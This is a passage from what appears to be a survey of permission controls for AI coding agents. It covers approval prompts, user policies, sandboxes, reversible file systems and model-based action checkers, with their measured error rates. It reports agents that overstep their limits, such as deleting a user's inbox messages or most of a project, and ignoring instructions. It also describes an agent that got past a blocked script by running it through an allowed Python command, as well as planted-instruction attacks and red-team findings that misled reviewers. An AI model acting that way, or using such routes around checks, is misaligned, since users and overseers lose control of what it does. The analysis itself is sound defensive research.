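The choice of command is a more serious limitation. The dangerous command replaced an ordinary one on the screen, so it did not follow from the tester's work. That should have made it easier for an attentive reader to spot, but some testers may have noticed the mismatch and assumed it was a fault in the test software.

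Overreach and honest mistakes usually look more plausible than that. Recognizing them can depend on knowing who owns a file, which database is live, or what the user meant by a vague request. A person working on their own project knows some of this, and the checker may not. The testers lacked that advantage because they worked in an unfamiliar environment, so the study provides little evidence about how people and the checker compare on such cases.

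Ordinary users could miss a larger share of dangerous commands than the testers did. Every tester met one within a single session, but an ordinary user may go weeks without seeing one and may stop looking. The study is good evidence that people who approve a stream of prompts will miss obvious dangers, but it doesn't measure how often a developer who knows the project and has something to lose would miss them.

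### Reading the 97% approval rate

Anthropic also cites the 97% approval rate for permission prompts in ordinary use as a sign that many people approve them by reflex. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% rate for Claude Code and likewise connect it with approval fatigue. But Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate is weak evidence that people approve by reflex.

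Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only that one, for an approval rate of 99.9%, while someone who approves every prompt without reading it would have a rate of 100%. These rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, and both are higher than the rate for actual users.

The same point holds for any reviewer. If *d* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *f* the false-block rate and *m* the miss rate, then:

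approval rate = (1 − *d*) × (1 − *f*) + *d* × *m*

If *d* is one in 1,000 and the approval rate is 97%, the false-block rate is about 2.9% if the reviewer catches every dangerous action and about 3.0% if the reviewer catches none. The approval rate can therefore be used to estimate how often people refuse harmless requests, but it is almost no help in determining whether they catch dangerous ones.

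In this example, users refuse 30 of every 1,000 prompts, and at most one of those refusals stops a dangerous action. Users presumably refuse the others for different reasons, such as to steer the agent away from a clumsy approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. That would also make refusals easier to interpret.

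Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. A rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users have become less attentive, or that agents have become better at proposing sensible commands. Saving allow rules should also lower the rate, because users are no longer prompted about requests they nearly always approve.

Anthropic also infers that users examine plans more closely than individual requests, because they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests. That may well be true, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because a plan contains many choices and a user may reject it over any one of them. If each step independently had a 3% chance of drawing an objection, a user would reject a 16-step plan about 39% of the time. Real objections are not independent and plans vary in length, but the calculation shows that a large gap could arise even if users paid the same attention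 to both.

Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to improve it, and it wastes little work because the agent has not started. By the time the agent asks to run a command, the user may already have removed the steps they disliked. People who ask for a plan have also chosen to spend time reviewing one.

To test whether users examine plans more carefully than single commands, researchers would need to plant comparable dangers in both and measure how often users catch them in each. Anthropic's tester study did this only for commands.

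### Fewer prompts and clearer ones

If repeated prompts make people less attentive, one remedy is to ask less often. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when actions inside a sandbox could run without approval. Developers also seem to want prompts at particular moments rather than evenly throughout a session. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

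*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes that cutting prompts improves safety only if the remaining prompts cover the dangerous actions. It simulates ten-task sessions in which each prompt makes the user more likely to approve the next one. The ranking of prompting policies changed with the assumed strength of this fatigue. Because the users were simulated, the study cannot show how quickly real people tire.

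The same study tested designs that tie an approval to the exact effect of an action. With simulated approvers, agents using these designs completed all 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task and no false blocks. But some harmful actions succeeded under every design because the policy allowed them without a prompt, so better prompts could not have prevented them. Moving the user's decisions earlier is not enough either. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), rules that participants set in advance blocked less overreach than deciding action by action.

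Another remedy is to give the reviewer more information. Hossain and colleagues tested a prompt that focuses on the consequence of an action. In the invoice example, the prompt quotes the user's restriction that the auditor should receive only totals, then states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and now proposes to send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded steps behind that statement. The decision remains with the reviewer because the prompt does not label the action as a violation.

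The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four kinds of prompt. Every participant made 12 decisions, six about legitimate requests and six about malicious ones, for 960 in total. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
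|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The approval rate for malicious requests was about 31 percentage points lower with the consequence prompt than with the plainest prompt, while the rate for legitimate requests was only about six points lower. Reviewers were therefore better at telling the two apart, not just more likely to refuse. Most of the improvement came from giving them the relevant facts.

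We can be less certain that organizing those facts around the consequence helped. The log and the consequence prompt, the last two in the table, contained the same information. Participants approved 39 of 120 malicious requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence prompt. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true effect given the data and the model, ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With 20 people per prompt, the study was too small to show whether the consequence prompt reduced approvals.

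The consequence prompt did not help when the violation depended on a connection across several earlier steps. Participants approved seven of 30 such malicious requests with it, the same number as with the log. Hossain and colleagues think that a single statement may compress those steps too much, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step explanation instead.

The study's main limitation is that half of the requests were malicious. Participants had good reason to suspect each one and to keep reading, unlike a developer whose agent asks to run harmless commands all day. This may partly explain why participants refused 45% of malicious requests even with the plainest prompt, compared with 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, although the participants and tasks also differed.

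Real danger is rare, so a prompt that helps people catch more dangerous actions may mostly add refusals of harmless ones. If the rates in the table held for 1,000 prompts of which one was dangerous, people shown the consequence prompt would stop about 0.3 more dangerous actions and refuse about 58 more harmless requests than people shown the plainest one. People would probably refuse fewer requests if they rarely met a malicious one, but they might also miss more of the malicious ones. At the median times in the table, 50 decisions would also take about 28 minutes with the consequence prompt, compared with 14 minutes with the plainest. Consequence prompts are therefore better suited to a few important decisions than to every command.

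These prompts also depend on software that can work out an action's consequences. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. In a separate test without human reviewers, it correctly flagged 107 of 120 violations. It found 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when its records were complete, but only 64% when they were partial. A prompt based on an incomplete history could reassure the user about a dangerous action, so the researchers want the prompt to show gaps in the evidence.

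A monitor that can explain a violation can often block it too. When the monitor could block actions, one test agent carried out harmful actions in six of 120 malicious runs, down from 52, and another in seven, down from 58. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. The researchers suggest letting the software decide clear cases and asking a person only when the monitor lacks evidence. That person would see fewer prompts, but each would probably require more thought.

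Zhong and colleagues propose postponing much of the review until after the action, when its effects are visible. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts or discards them. It also shows the agent what each command changed, so the agent can undo its own mistakes. YoloFS still asks for permission before the agent can access sensitive files, because nobody can take back a secret once the agent has read it.

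On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS matched the normal success rate of 99% with fewer interruptions for the user. Zhong and colleagues also tested agents on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent took the change to be part of its task, so protection depended on the user spotting it in the final review. YoloFS covers only files on the user's machine, so it could not hold back a deletion on a remote server.

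## Setting rules and hard limits in advance

The main advantage of setting limits before a session starts, rather than approving actions one at a time, is that the limits still apply when the user is tired. They are difficult to set because the user has to decide about actions that the agent has not yet proposed. A limit also cannot be more reliable than the mechanism that enforces it.

| Limit | What enforces it | What it cannot stop |
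|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the chat or in a project file | Nothing beyond the model's own compliance | An agent that ignores, loses or misreads it |
| Read-only mode | The harness or the operating system | Reading secrets |
| Deny rule for a command | The harness, which matches the command's text | The same effect produced by a different command |
| Policy by type of consequence | The harness, once a person or a model has sorted the tools into types | Wrongly sorted tools, and anything the user approves under "ask" |
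| Sandbox | The operating system | Damage inside the boundary |
| Reversible file system | The file system | Effects beyond the user's own files |

### Why an instruction is not a limit

Yan recounts a 2026 Fast Company report that Meta's AI safety director had told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction relied on the model to comply, whereas a permission prompt would have held each deletion until she answered.

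Instructions fail in two main ways. In the public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues studied, 38 agents ignored an explicit instruction, and 28 lost one when the harness condensed a long session (some reports involved both). A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it cannot follow one that is no longer in its context.

Many teams put their instructions in a file at the top of the project, which the agent reads at the start of each session. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared such a file with a gate, a simple filter that blocks forbidden requests to a service. Three coding agents, running without permission prompts, worked on tasks that tempted them to use a forbidden route, take a destructive shortcut or obey a planted instruction. They attempted forbidden requests in five of 90 gated steps, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate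 blocked every attempt. In runs with no gate and a neutral file in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service in seven of 45.

These results are stronger evidence for the gate than against the rules file. Because of a scripting error, the tests never ran the file without the gate, so the study cannot show whether the file alone would have prevented anything. One agent, Codex, passed 67.7% of hidden tests with the file, compared with 99.0% without it, because it followed a general rule that conflicted with the task.

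### What read-only mode protects

Read-only mode is common in coding agents but rarely on by default. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 agents and confirmed that 31 had the mode. In 30 of those, the user has to turn it on.

They also measured the effects of several limits. They wrote 23 coding tasks and planted misleading or malicious material in the project files, tools and services the agent would use. Six agents, all running the language model GLM-5.2, attempted the tasks ten times with each limit on and, where the product allowed it, ten times with it off. Automatic checks recorded how many of the attacker's intended effects occurred and how many of the user's requirements the agent met.

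| Limit | Attack effects that occurred, off → on | User requirements met, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| No network access | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |

Each limit was tested on its own tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the limits. All the attacks relied on planted material, so the figures provide little evidence about overreach.

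Read-only mode stopped nearly all of the few attack effects, reducing them from ten of 120 to one of 120. It also halved the work done. Of the 367 requirements that agents no longer met, 347 called for lasting changes, which the mode is designed to prevent. The mode therefore suits work that needs no changes, such as exploring unfamiliar code or drafting a plan.

An agent in read-only mode can still open private files, such as a list of passwords, unless the user sets limits. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a built-in set of commands for printing and searching files, which it runs in every mode without a permission prompt. Users can restrict these commands with an ask or deny rule, and a separate setting covers reads outside the project folder.

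Once the agent has read a password, the password is part of the session. Michael and Roesner point out that agents running on a company's servers send their input there, so the provider receives the password even if the agent never misuses it. Of the 21 research systems they surveyed, only one tried to prevent this. The password can also stay in the conversation after the user leaves read-only mode, when the agent may have enough network access to leak it.

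### Rules that match commands

Claude Code checks deny rules before allow rules, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. If an administrator denies every command of a cloud provider's tool, an allow rule cannot restore even the harmless commands that only list files. This is inconvenient, but it prevents an allow rule saved in haste from overriding a prohibition.

Allow rules are risky when they permit more than the user intended. Suppose an agent keeps asking to run a project's tests with Python, and the user allows every command that begins with "python". Python runs whatever instructions a script contains, and a script can delete files, read passwords, send data over the network or start other programs. Because the rule checks only the first word of the command, the user has approved nearly anything the agent could do with the user's own access.

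The same problem affects interpreters for other languages and the commands that package managers use to run scripts. Auto mode suspends rules this broad if they are on Anthropic's list, but Anthropic concedes that the list will always be incomplete.

In one of the benchmark's trials, the task materials falsely described an unauthorized script as a required check. The harness for Qwen Code, a coding agent, refused to run the script directly, but the agent ran it through Python, which was on the list of allowed commands. All three harmful effects followed. The agent also met all six of the user's requirements, so the problem wasn't visible in the finished work. In another trial with the same settings, the agent completed the task without the script.

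The protection from a list of allowed commands varied widely between products. With the list on, 18.3% of attack effects still occurred in Qwen Code and 23.3% in Claude Code, compared with 80.0% in Codex and 95.0% in gptme, an open-source agent. An administrator who knows only that a product supports such lists can infer little about how well they work there.

Lists of forbidden commands did much better than their reputation suggests. Across the four agents that Zhu and colleagues could test with and without them, the lists cut attack effects from 41.7% to 1.3%. The agents also met more of the user's requirements, and much of that gain came from keeping secret signing keys out of reports, which the keys would have made unusable. However, the researchers knew which harmful steps their tasks invited, while a user has to guess. Deny rules match commands, not effects, so they protect well against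 the usual form of a known mistake but give little assurance against an agent that tries something else. They are still worth writing, though few users write them.

A strict rule can also backfire if the user removes it to get work done. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, a user turned off delete protection in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, so the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

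### Rules for people who do not write code

Few people want to write rules about commands, and researchers have proposed many alternatives. Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposals by how the user expresses a policy, how the system turns it into rules, and what enforces those rules. Users might write plain sentences, choose from fixed options, fill in a structured rule, or write a program. Some systems need no policy from the user and infer one from the task.

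Twelve of the proposed systems try to reduce the user's effort, 11 express policies in a precise formal language, and 12 enforce policies predictably, through ordinary software or the user's decision rather than a model's judgment. No system fully achieves all three aims. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later.

The five commercial products Michael and Roesner tried generally made it easier to change permissions, but their labels could be misleading. Under a setting called "Needs approval", Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, apparently because a model had classified the user's request as sufficient permission. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the researchers found no way within the app to revoke an old session's access to a folder.

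One promising idea is to write rules about the consequences of an action rather than about specific tools. A person who has never heard of a particular payment tool can still decide that an agent must ask before it spends money. To apply that rule, the harness needs a record of which tools spend money. Yan built software that uses a language model to label tools by type of action, based on their names, descriptions and inputs. On 100 previously unseen tools, its labels matched those of human reviewers 90% of the time for the main type of action and 69% of the time for the full set of types.

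Such errors weaken the rules. In a simulation on a deliberately difficult set of tools, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share missed to 11% but raised the share wrongly stopped to 7%. Yan did not test tools with deceptive descriptions. Yan concluded that the sorting was not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

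### When users write their own policy

Yan's main experiment avoided the sorting problem by using categories a researcher had checked. In August 2026, 113 US residents who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. The day's goals required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

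Each participant used one of three designs. The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model approved some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group wrote a policy beforehand by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For this group, five actions had none of these consequences and ran automatically.

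| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate for prompts about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people who wrote a policy blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than people in the automated-review group (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the required actions through.

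The second group's result doesn't measure how well a model blocks overreach, because the reviewing model could only approve an action or pass it on to a person. It passed on all seven overreach actions, and people made every decision to block.

The policies did little because most of their rules postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

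When participants chose "ask", they saw the same prompts as the first group, so that choice did not have to weaken protection. If they had approved those prompts at the first group's rate, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than the first group did, so the whole gap came from how they answered the prompts.

Part of the explanation could be that the strictest people had chosen "never" and so weren't prompted, leaving the more permissive ones to answer. That can't account for all of it, because even if participants would have refused every overreach action that never reached a prompt, they would still have approved 133 of 245 (54%), compared with 40% in the first group. Writing a policy may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment cannot test that.

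Participants' earlier answers also suggest a problem with the prompts. Before the simulated day, participants judged examples of what an assistant might do. In 56 cases, a prompt later proposed an overreach action that the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of these. Even so, people in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

Some people probably chose "ask" because the categories were broad. Most categories contained both required and unwanted actions, so "never" could have blocked useful work. In the private-information category, both actions were overreach, but 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". They could not have known that "never" would block no useful work there.

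The study has other weaknesses. Nobody's money or data was at risk, and participants spent only about two minutes making the day's decisions. After the original random assignment, Yan recruited extra participants for the policy group alone. However, the gap between the policy group and the first group was larger in the original sample, at 25.0 points, though only 16 people in that sample had written a policy.

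### Why these participants refused more than Anthropic's testers

People who had to review every action in Yan's study blocked 59.6% of overreach, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Differences between the studies probably explain much of the gap.

Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language and gave the amount, recipient or data involved. Deciding whether an assistant should buy a lounge pass takes no technical knowledge, unlike judging a shell command. There were also few prompts, and seven of the 18 actions overreached, so people had reason to keep checking. Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do.

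A refusal also meant something different, since someone might turn down a lounge pass simply because they did not want one, without noticing that it went beyond the task. The action that the first group approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which was overreach only because nobody had asked for it. Excluding that action raises the group's blocking rate to 68%.

Neither study shows which difference mattered most. But plain wording and few prompts are evidently not enough, because the policy group had both and approved two-thirds of the overreach it saw.

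### Predicting the user's answer

Another way to avoid repeated prompts is to predict how the user would answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people recruited online which personal data an imaginary assistant could share with various tools. They then combined a language model, which was given some of a person's earlier answers, with data about people who had answered similarly. The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Without any earlier answers from the person, its accuracy was 66.9%, and a few answers improved it noticeably. Accuracy rose to 94.4% for its high-confidence predictions, but the user would have to decide the other cases.

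These accuracy figures do not show that prediction prevents harm, because they measure agreement with what people chose, and people often chose badly. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Only 18.7% of participants made appropriate choices for at least 90% of the data types they saw. A perfect predictor could save users effort, but it would repeat their mistakes without giving them another chance to notice them.

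### Sandboxes

A sandbox avoids both problems because it does not interpret commands or predict preferences. In the benchmark, blocking network access prevented almost all of the attacks' effects.

Without network access, agents met 162 fewer requirements, 161 of which involved the network. In one task, the agent had to repair a project's list of outside packages, which meant downloading them. With the network available, every attack on Claude Code succeeded, because installing a package also sent data to the attacker. Without it, no attack succeeded, but the agent could not finish the installation, and the share of requirements it met fell from 96% to 76%. Allowing only approved addresses is a compromise, but it does not stop attacks that come through them.

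Limits on where agents can write files barely reduced the amount of work they completed, but the limits didn't work in every agent. Users therefore cannot assume that a limit works just because it appears in the settings. Turning the limits on cut the rate of attack effects from 100% to zero in Codex and from 90% to zero in gptme, but the rate stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code.

Sandboxes also block legitimate work that their designers did not foresee. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that stopped test suites, software builds and programs that use the graphics processor. Many products then offer to rerun the blocked command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers encourage users to turn the sandbox off. As of spring 2026, Codex and Cursor turned the sandbox on by default and offered this fallback. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot left it off unless the user enabled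 it, and OpenCode had no sandbox.

A hard limit can turn back into an uninformative prompt when the agent is allowed to ask for an exception. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 ordinary-looking commands with hidden destructive effects, Codex's sandbox stopped all of them, but Codex then asked for permission to run each one outside the sandbox. The prompt showed the command but not what it would destroy, so the outcome depended on a person who had no better information than before.

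### Changes that users can take back

Another approach is to let the agent act but make its changes reversible. YoloFS, a file system, holds an agent's changes back until the user accepts them and takes a snapshot after each command. If a command deletes something it shouldn't have, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try another way. YoloFS also keeps the abandoned versions so the user can see what went wrong.

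YoloFS attaches its permission rules to files and folders instead of commands. When an agent's command first tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user, who can save the answer as a rule. If the user does not respond in time, YoloFS denies access. A rule applies no matter which program opens the file, which closes the gap that broad Python rules leave, at least for files.

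Version control offers some of the same protection, but Git tracks only selected files within a project, and developers often exclude large files and those that contain passwords. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete.

On the 11 commands with hidden effects, Claude Code without YoloFS let the damage happen in 10 cases and stopped to ask in one. With YoloFS, the original files survived in all 11 cases, pending the user's final review. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. No people took part, and it is unknown how carefully a tired user would read the final list of changes after a long session.

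On routine file tasks, YoloFS and Codex each interrupted the user 0.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, 1.3 for Copilot and 2.2 for Gemini CLI. YoloFS hardly slowed the computer. Reading and writing a large file took about as long as usual, and after a large software build, making more than 100,000 changed files permanent added 3.5 seconds. YoloFS currently runs only on Linux.

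Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases and online services, whose contents YoloFS cannot restore, could also show what the agent changed, let the user undo it, and ask before anything irreversible. Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. If a service offers neither, the user has to deny the agent access or have someone approve the action before it runs.

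## Letting a second model approve actions

The permission checker in auto mode does not tire, and it caught 89% of the planted commands in Anthropic's tester study, which were clearly dangerous. But when independent researchers later tested checkers on routine-looking actions that went beyond what the user meant to allow, the checkers allowed most of them.

### One deletion, step by step

According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, if Claude Code tries to delete old branches from the team's server in auto mode, it first applies any deny rules and explicit ask rules, as it does in the other modes.

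If no rule applies, Claude Code tests whether the action can skip the checker. Anthropic maintains a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and these run immediately. Edits to files inside the project folder and actions that match the user's own narrow allow rules also run immediately. Deleting branches on a server fits none of these exemptions, so the command goes to the checker, along with other terminal commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations outside the project.

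The checker works in two stages. The first quickly answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. Commands that pass this check run, and flagged commands go to a second check, which reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions pass the first check, so few need the slower second one.

The checker compares the action with more than twenty block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user authorized. The block rules cover actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, or affect other people's work. One exception allows the agent to install software packages that the project already lists. Anything the agent chose counts as unauthorized until the user approves it. Here, the user mentioned old branches, but the agent chose the server and decided which branches counted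 as old, so the checker should block the deletion.

When an action is blocked, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer path without working around the block. The agent could, for instance, show the user the branches it found and ask which ones to delete. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops the process if it is a scripted run with nobody to ask.

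The user can usually authorize a blocked action by asking for it explicitly. By August 2026, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the checker should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

An agent can also delegate work to a second agent, which receives the task as if it were a message from the user. Everything in the task then looks authorized to the checker, so the checker reviews the task before the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's actions when that agent finishes. If the checker finds a problem in the second review, it only attaches a warning to the results.

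Administrators can tell the checker which code repositories, storage and services their organization trusts. By default, Anthropic limits that trust to the working folder and the servers linked to the current repository. The defaults also change. In March 2026, the block rules covered pushing directly to a project's main branch, but according to the current documentation, auto mode allows pushes to any branch of the repository in use. Test results therefore apply to the version and configuration tested.

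### What the checker does not read

Claude Code's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code first removes all of the agent's explanations and all tool results from the session.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose because it could persuade the checker to make a bad decision. The agent might claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a branch was definitely its own. Without these claims, the checker has to judge the action itself.

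Tool outputs include web pages and files, where an attacker may have planted instructions. If the checker read them, the same text could mislead both the agent and the checker. Anthropic argues that the checker rarely needs this material. When an agent tries to send stored passwords to an unknown address, the checker can see that the user never asked for it without reading the file that prompted the attempt.

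Anthropic also tested two alternatives. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the checker worse at judging overreach, possibly because the longer record was harder to read and reflected more of the agent's own view of events. Showing the checker only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the checker then blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

The drawback is that the checker often cannot determine what a command will affect. In the "cancel my job" incident, the agent found the job in a list, but the checker cannot read tool outputs like that list. It receives only a command to cancel a particular job, so it cannot determine whose job that is or whether the agent made up the job's number.

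Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. The checker now receives the repository's current state before a command that could discard unsaved changes. Before a push, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

### How Codex's reviewer differs

OpenAI's reviewing model for Codex does the same job under different conditions, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes.

| | Claude Code's checker | Codex's reviewer |
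|---|---|---|
| When it reviews an action | When no rule or exemption settles the matter first | When the action needs approval, usually to leave the sandbox |
| What it reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls, plus some facts about the repository | The same messages and calls, plus tool outputs and the agent's visible updates |
| Whether it can investigate | Only through the built-in repository checks | It can run read-only checks, but rarely does |
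| When repeated blocks stop the agent | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |

Codex's reviewer could find that a job belongs to a colleague, but it also reads material that an attacker may have written. It does not see the agent's hidden reasoning.

The two products also combine risk and authorization differently. Claude Code's checker determines whether the user authorized a risky action. OpenAI's reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has given enough authorization, and a low-risk action even if the user never asked for it.

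If the reviewer denies an action, the user can approve one retry of exactly that action. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can deny it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

In OpenAI's own tests, Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. The synthetic cases covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Red-teamers, who look for weaknesses, also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

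### Anthropic's own error rates

Anthropic published its first results for auto mode in March 2026. It used 10,000 real tool calls from its employees to measure how often the checker blocked legitimate work. To measure misses, it used 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Legitimate actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
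| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check makes auto mode usable by cutting the number of ordinary actions blocked from about 850 to about 40 out of 10,000. But it also released some dangerous actions that the first check had flagged, and these make up about six in ten of the overreach cases that the full system missed.

The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents about nine misses among 52 actions. Even if those 52 were a random sample of all overreach, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic also used its set of real overreach cases to tune the fast check, which may have made the results better than they would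 be on new cases.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the checker took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the checker's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

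In a later two-week exercise with Anthropic, Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo then gave Anthropic recommendations and examples of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it the facts about repositories described above and clearer rules for handling data.

Apollo retested the checker on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across these attacks and the ones Apollo had shared with Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks is better evidence, because Anthropic could have adapted the checker to the shared ones. Anthropic did not report whether the new version also blocked more legitimate work.

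The 7% rate comes from Apollo's deliberately malicious attacks, so it does not show that overreach had become less of a problem since the 17% result. A malicious action can be easier to recognize than a helpful one that goes slightly too far, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

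### Tests with unstated limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the first independent evaluation of auto mode. The researchers built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to delete Git branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Some requests named the exact target, while others referred to a ticket number or a range of tickets. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which targets the agent was allowed to change.

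The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in isolated containers with simulated tools. It attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected targets outside the permitted set. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

Two failures contributed to this result. The checker never reviewed 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) because they were edits to files inside the project folder, and 51 of those edits were out of scope. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, it approved 64 of the 91 out-of-scope actions (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 permitted ones (31.9%).

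The checker's mistakes mattered more than the gap in its coverage. If it had checked every out-of-scope action but made mistakes at the same rate, it would have stopped about 30% of them instead of 19%. A checker that made no mistakes but had the same gap in coverage would have stopped 64%.

The coverage gap also depended on how the researchers built the simulation. Stored files appeared as entries in a project file, and when the agent could not find the expected deletion tool, it often edited that file instead. Removing an entry counted as deleting the stored file. Some real projects work similarly, using configuration files to control servers, but in many others such an edit would delete nothing. Even without the file-deletion tasks, auto mode let through 37 of 58 out-of-scope actions (64%).

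Auto mode made little difference to the final outcomes. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 38 in bypass mode. All the improvement came from tasks that involved restarting services, where safe completions rose from 14 to 19 of 32. With only one run per request in each mode, an overall difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

The checker blocked a larger share of actions when the request concerned a high-impact environment, such as a production system. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, so it was not much better at telling permitted targets from forbidden ones.

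The language model Claude Opus labeled the actions, which could have introduced errors. A person independently checked 50 of the actions and agreed with Claude's label on 44. Changing all six disputed labels would have lowered the overall miss rate only to 79.6%. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their result directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together.

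In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They checked the actions against executable answer keys, so the labels didn't depend on a model's judgment. They also configured Codex to request approval before running commands that change something inside the sandbox, which it normally does without review.

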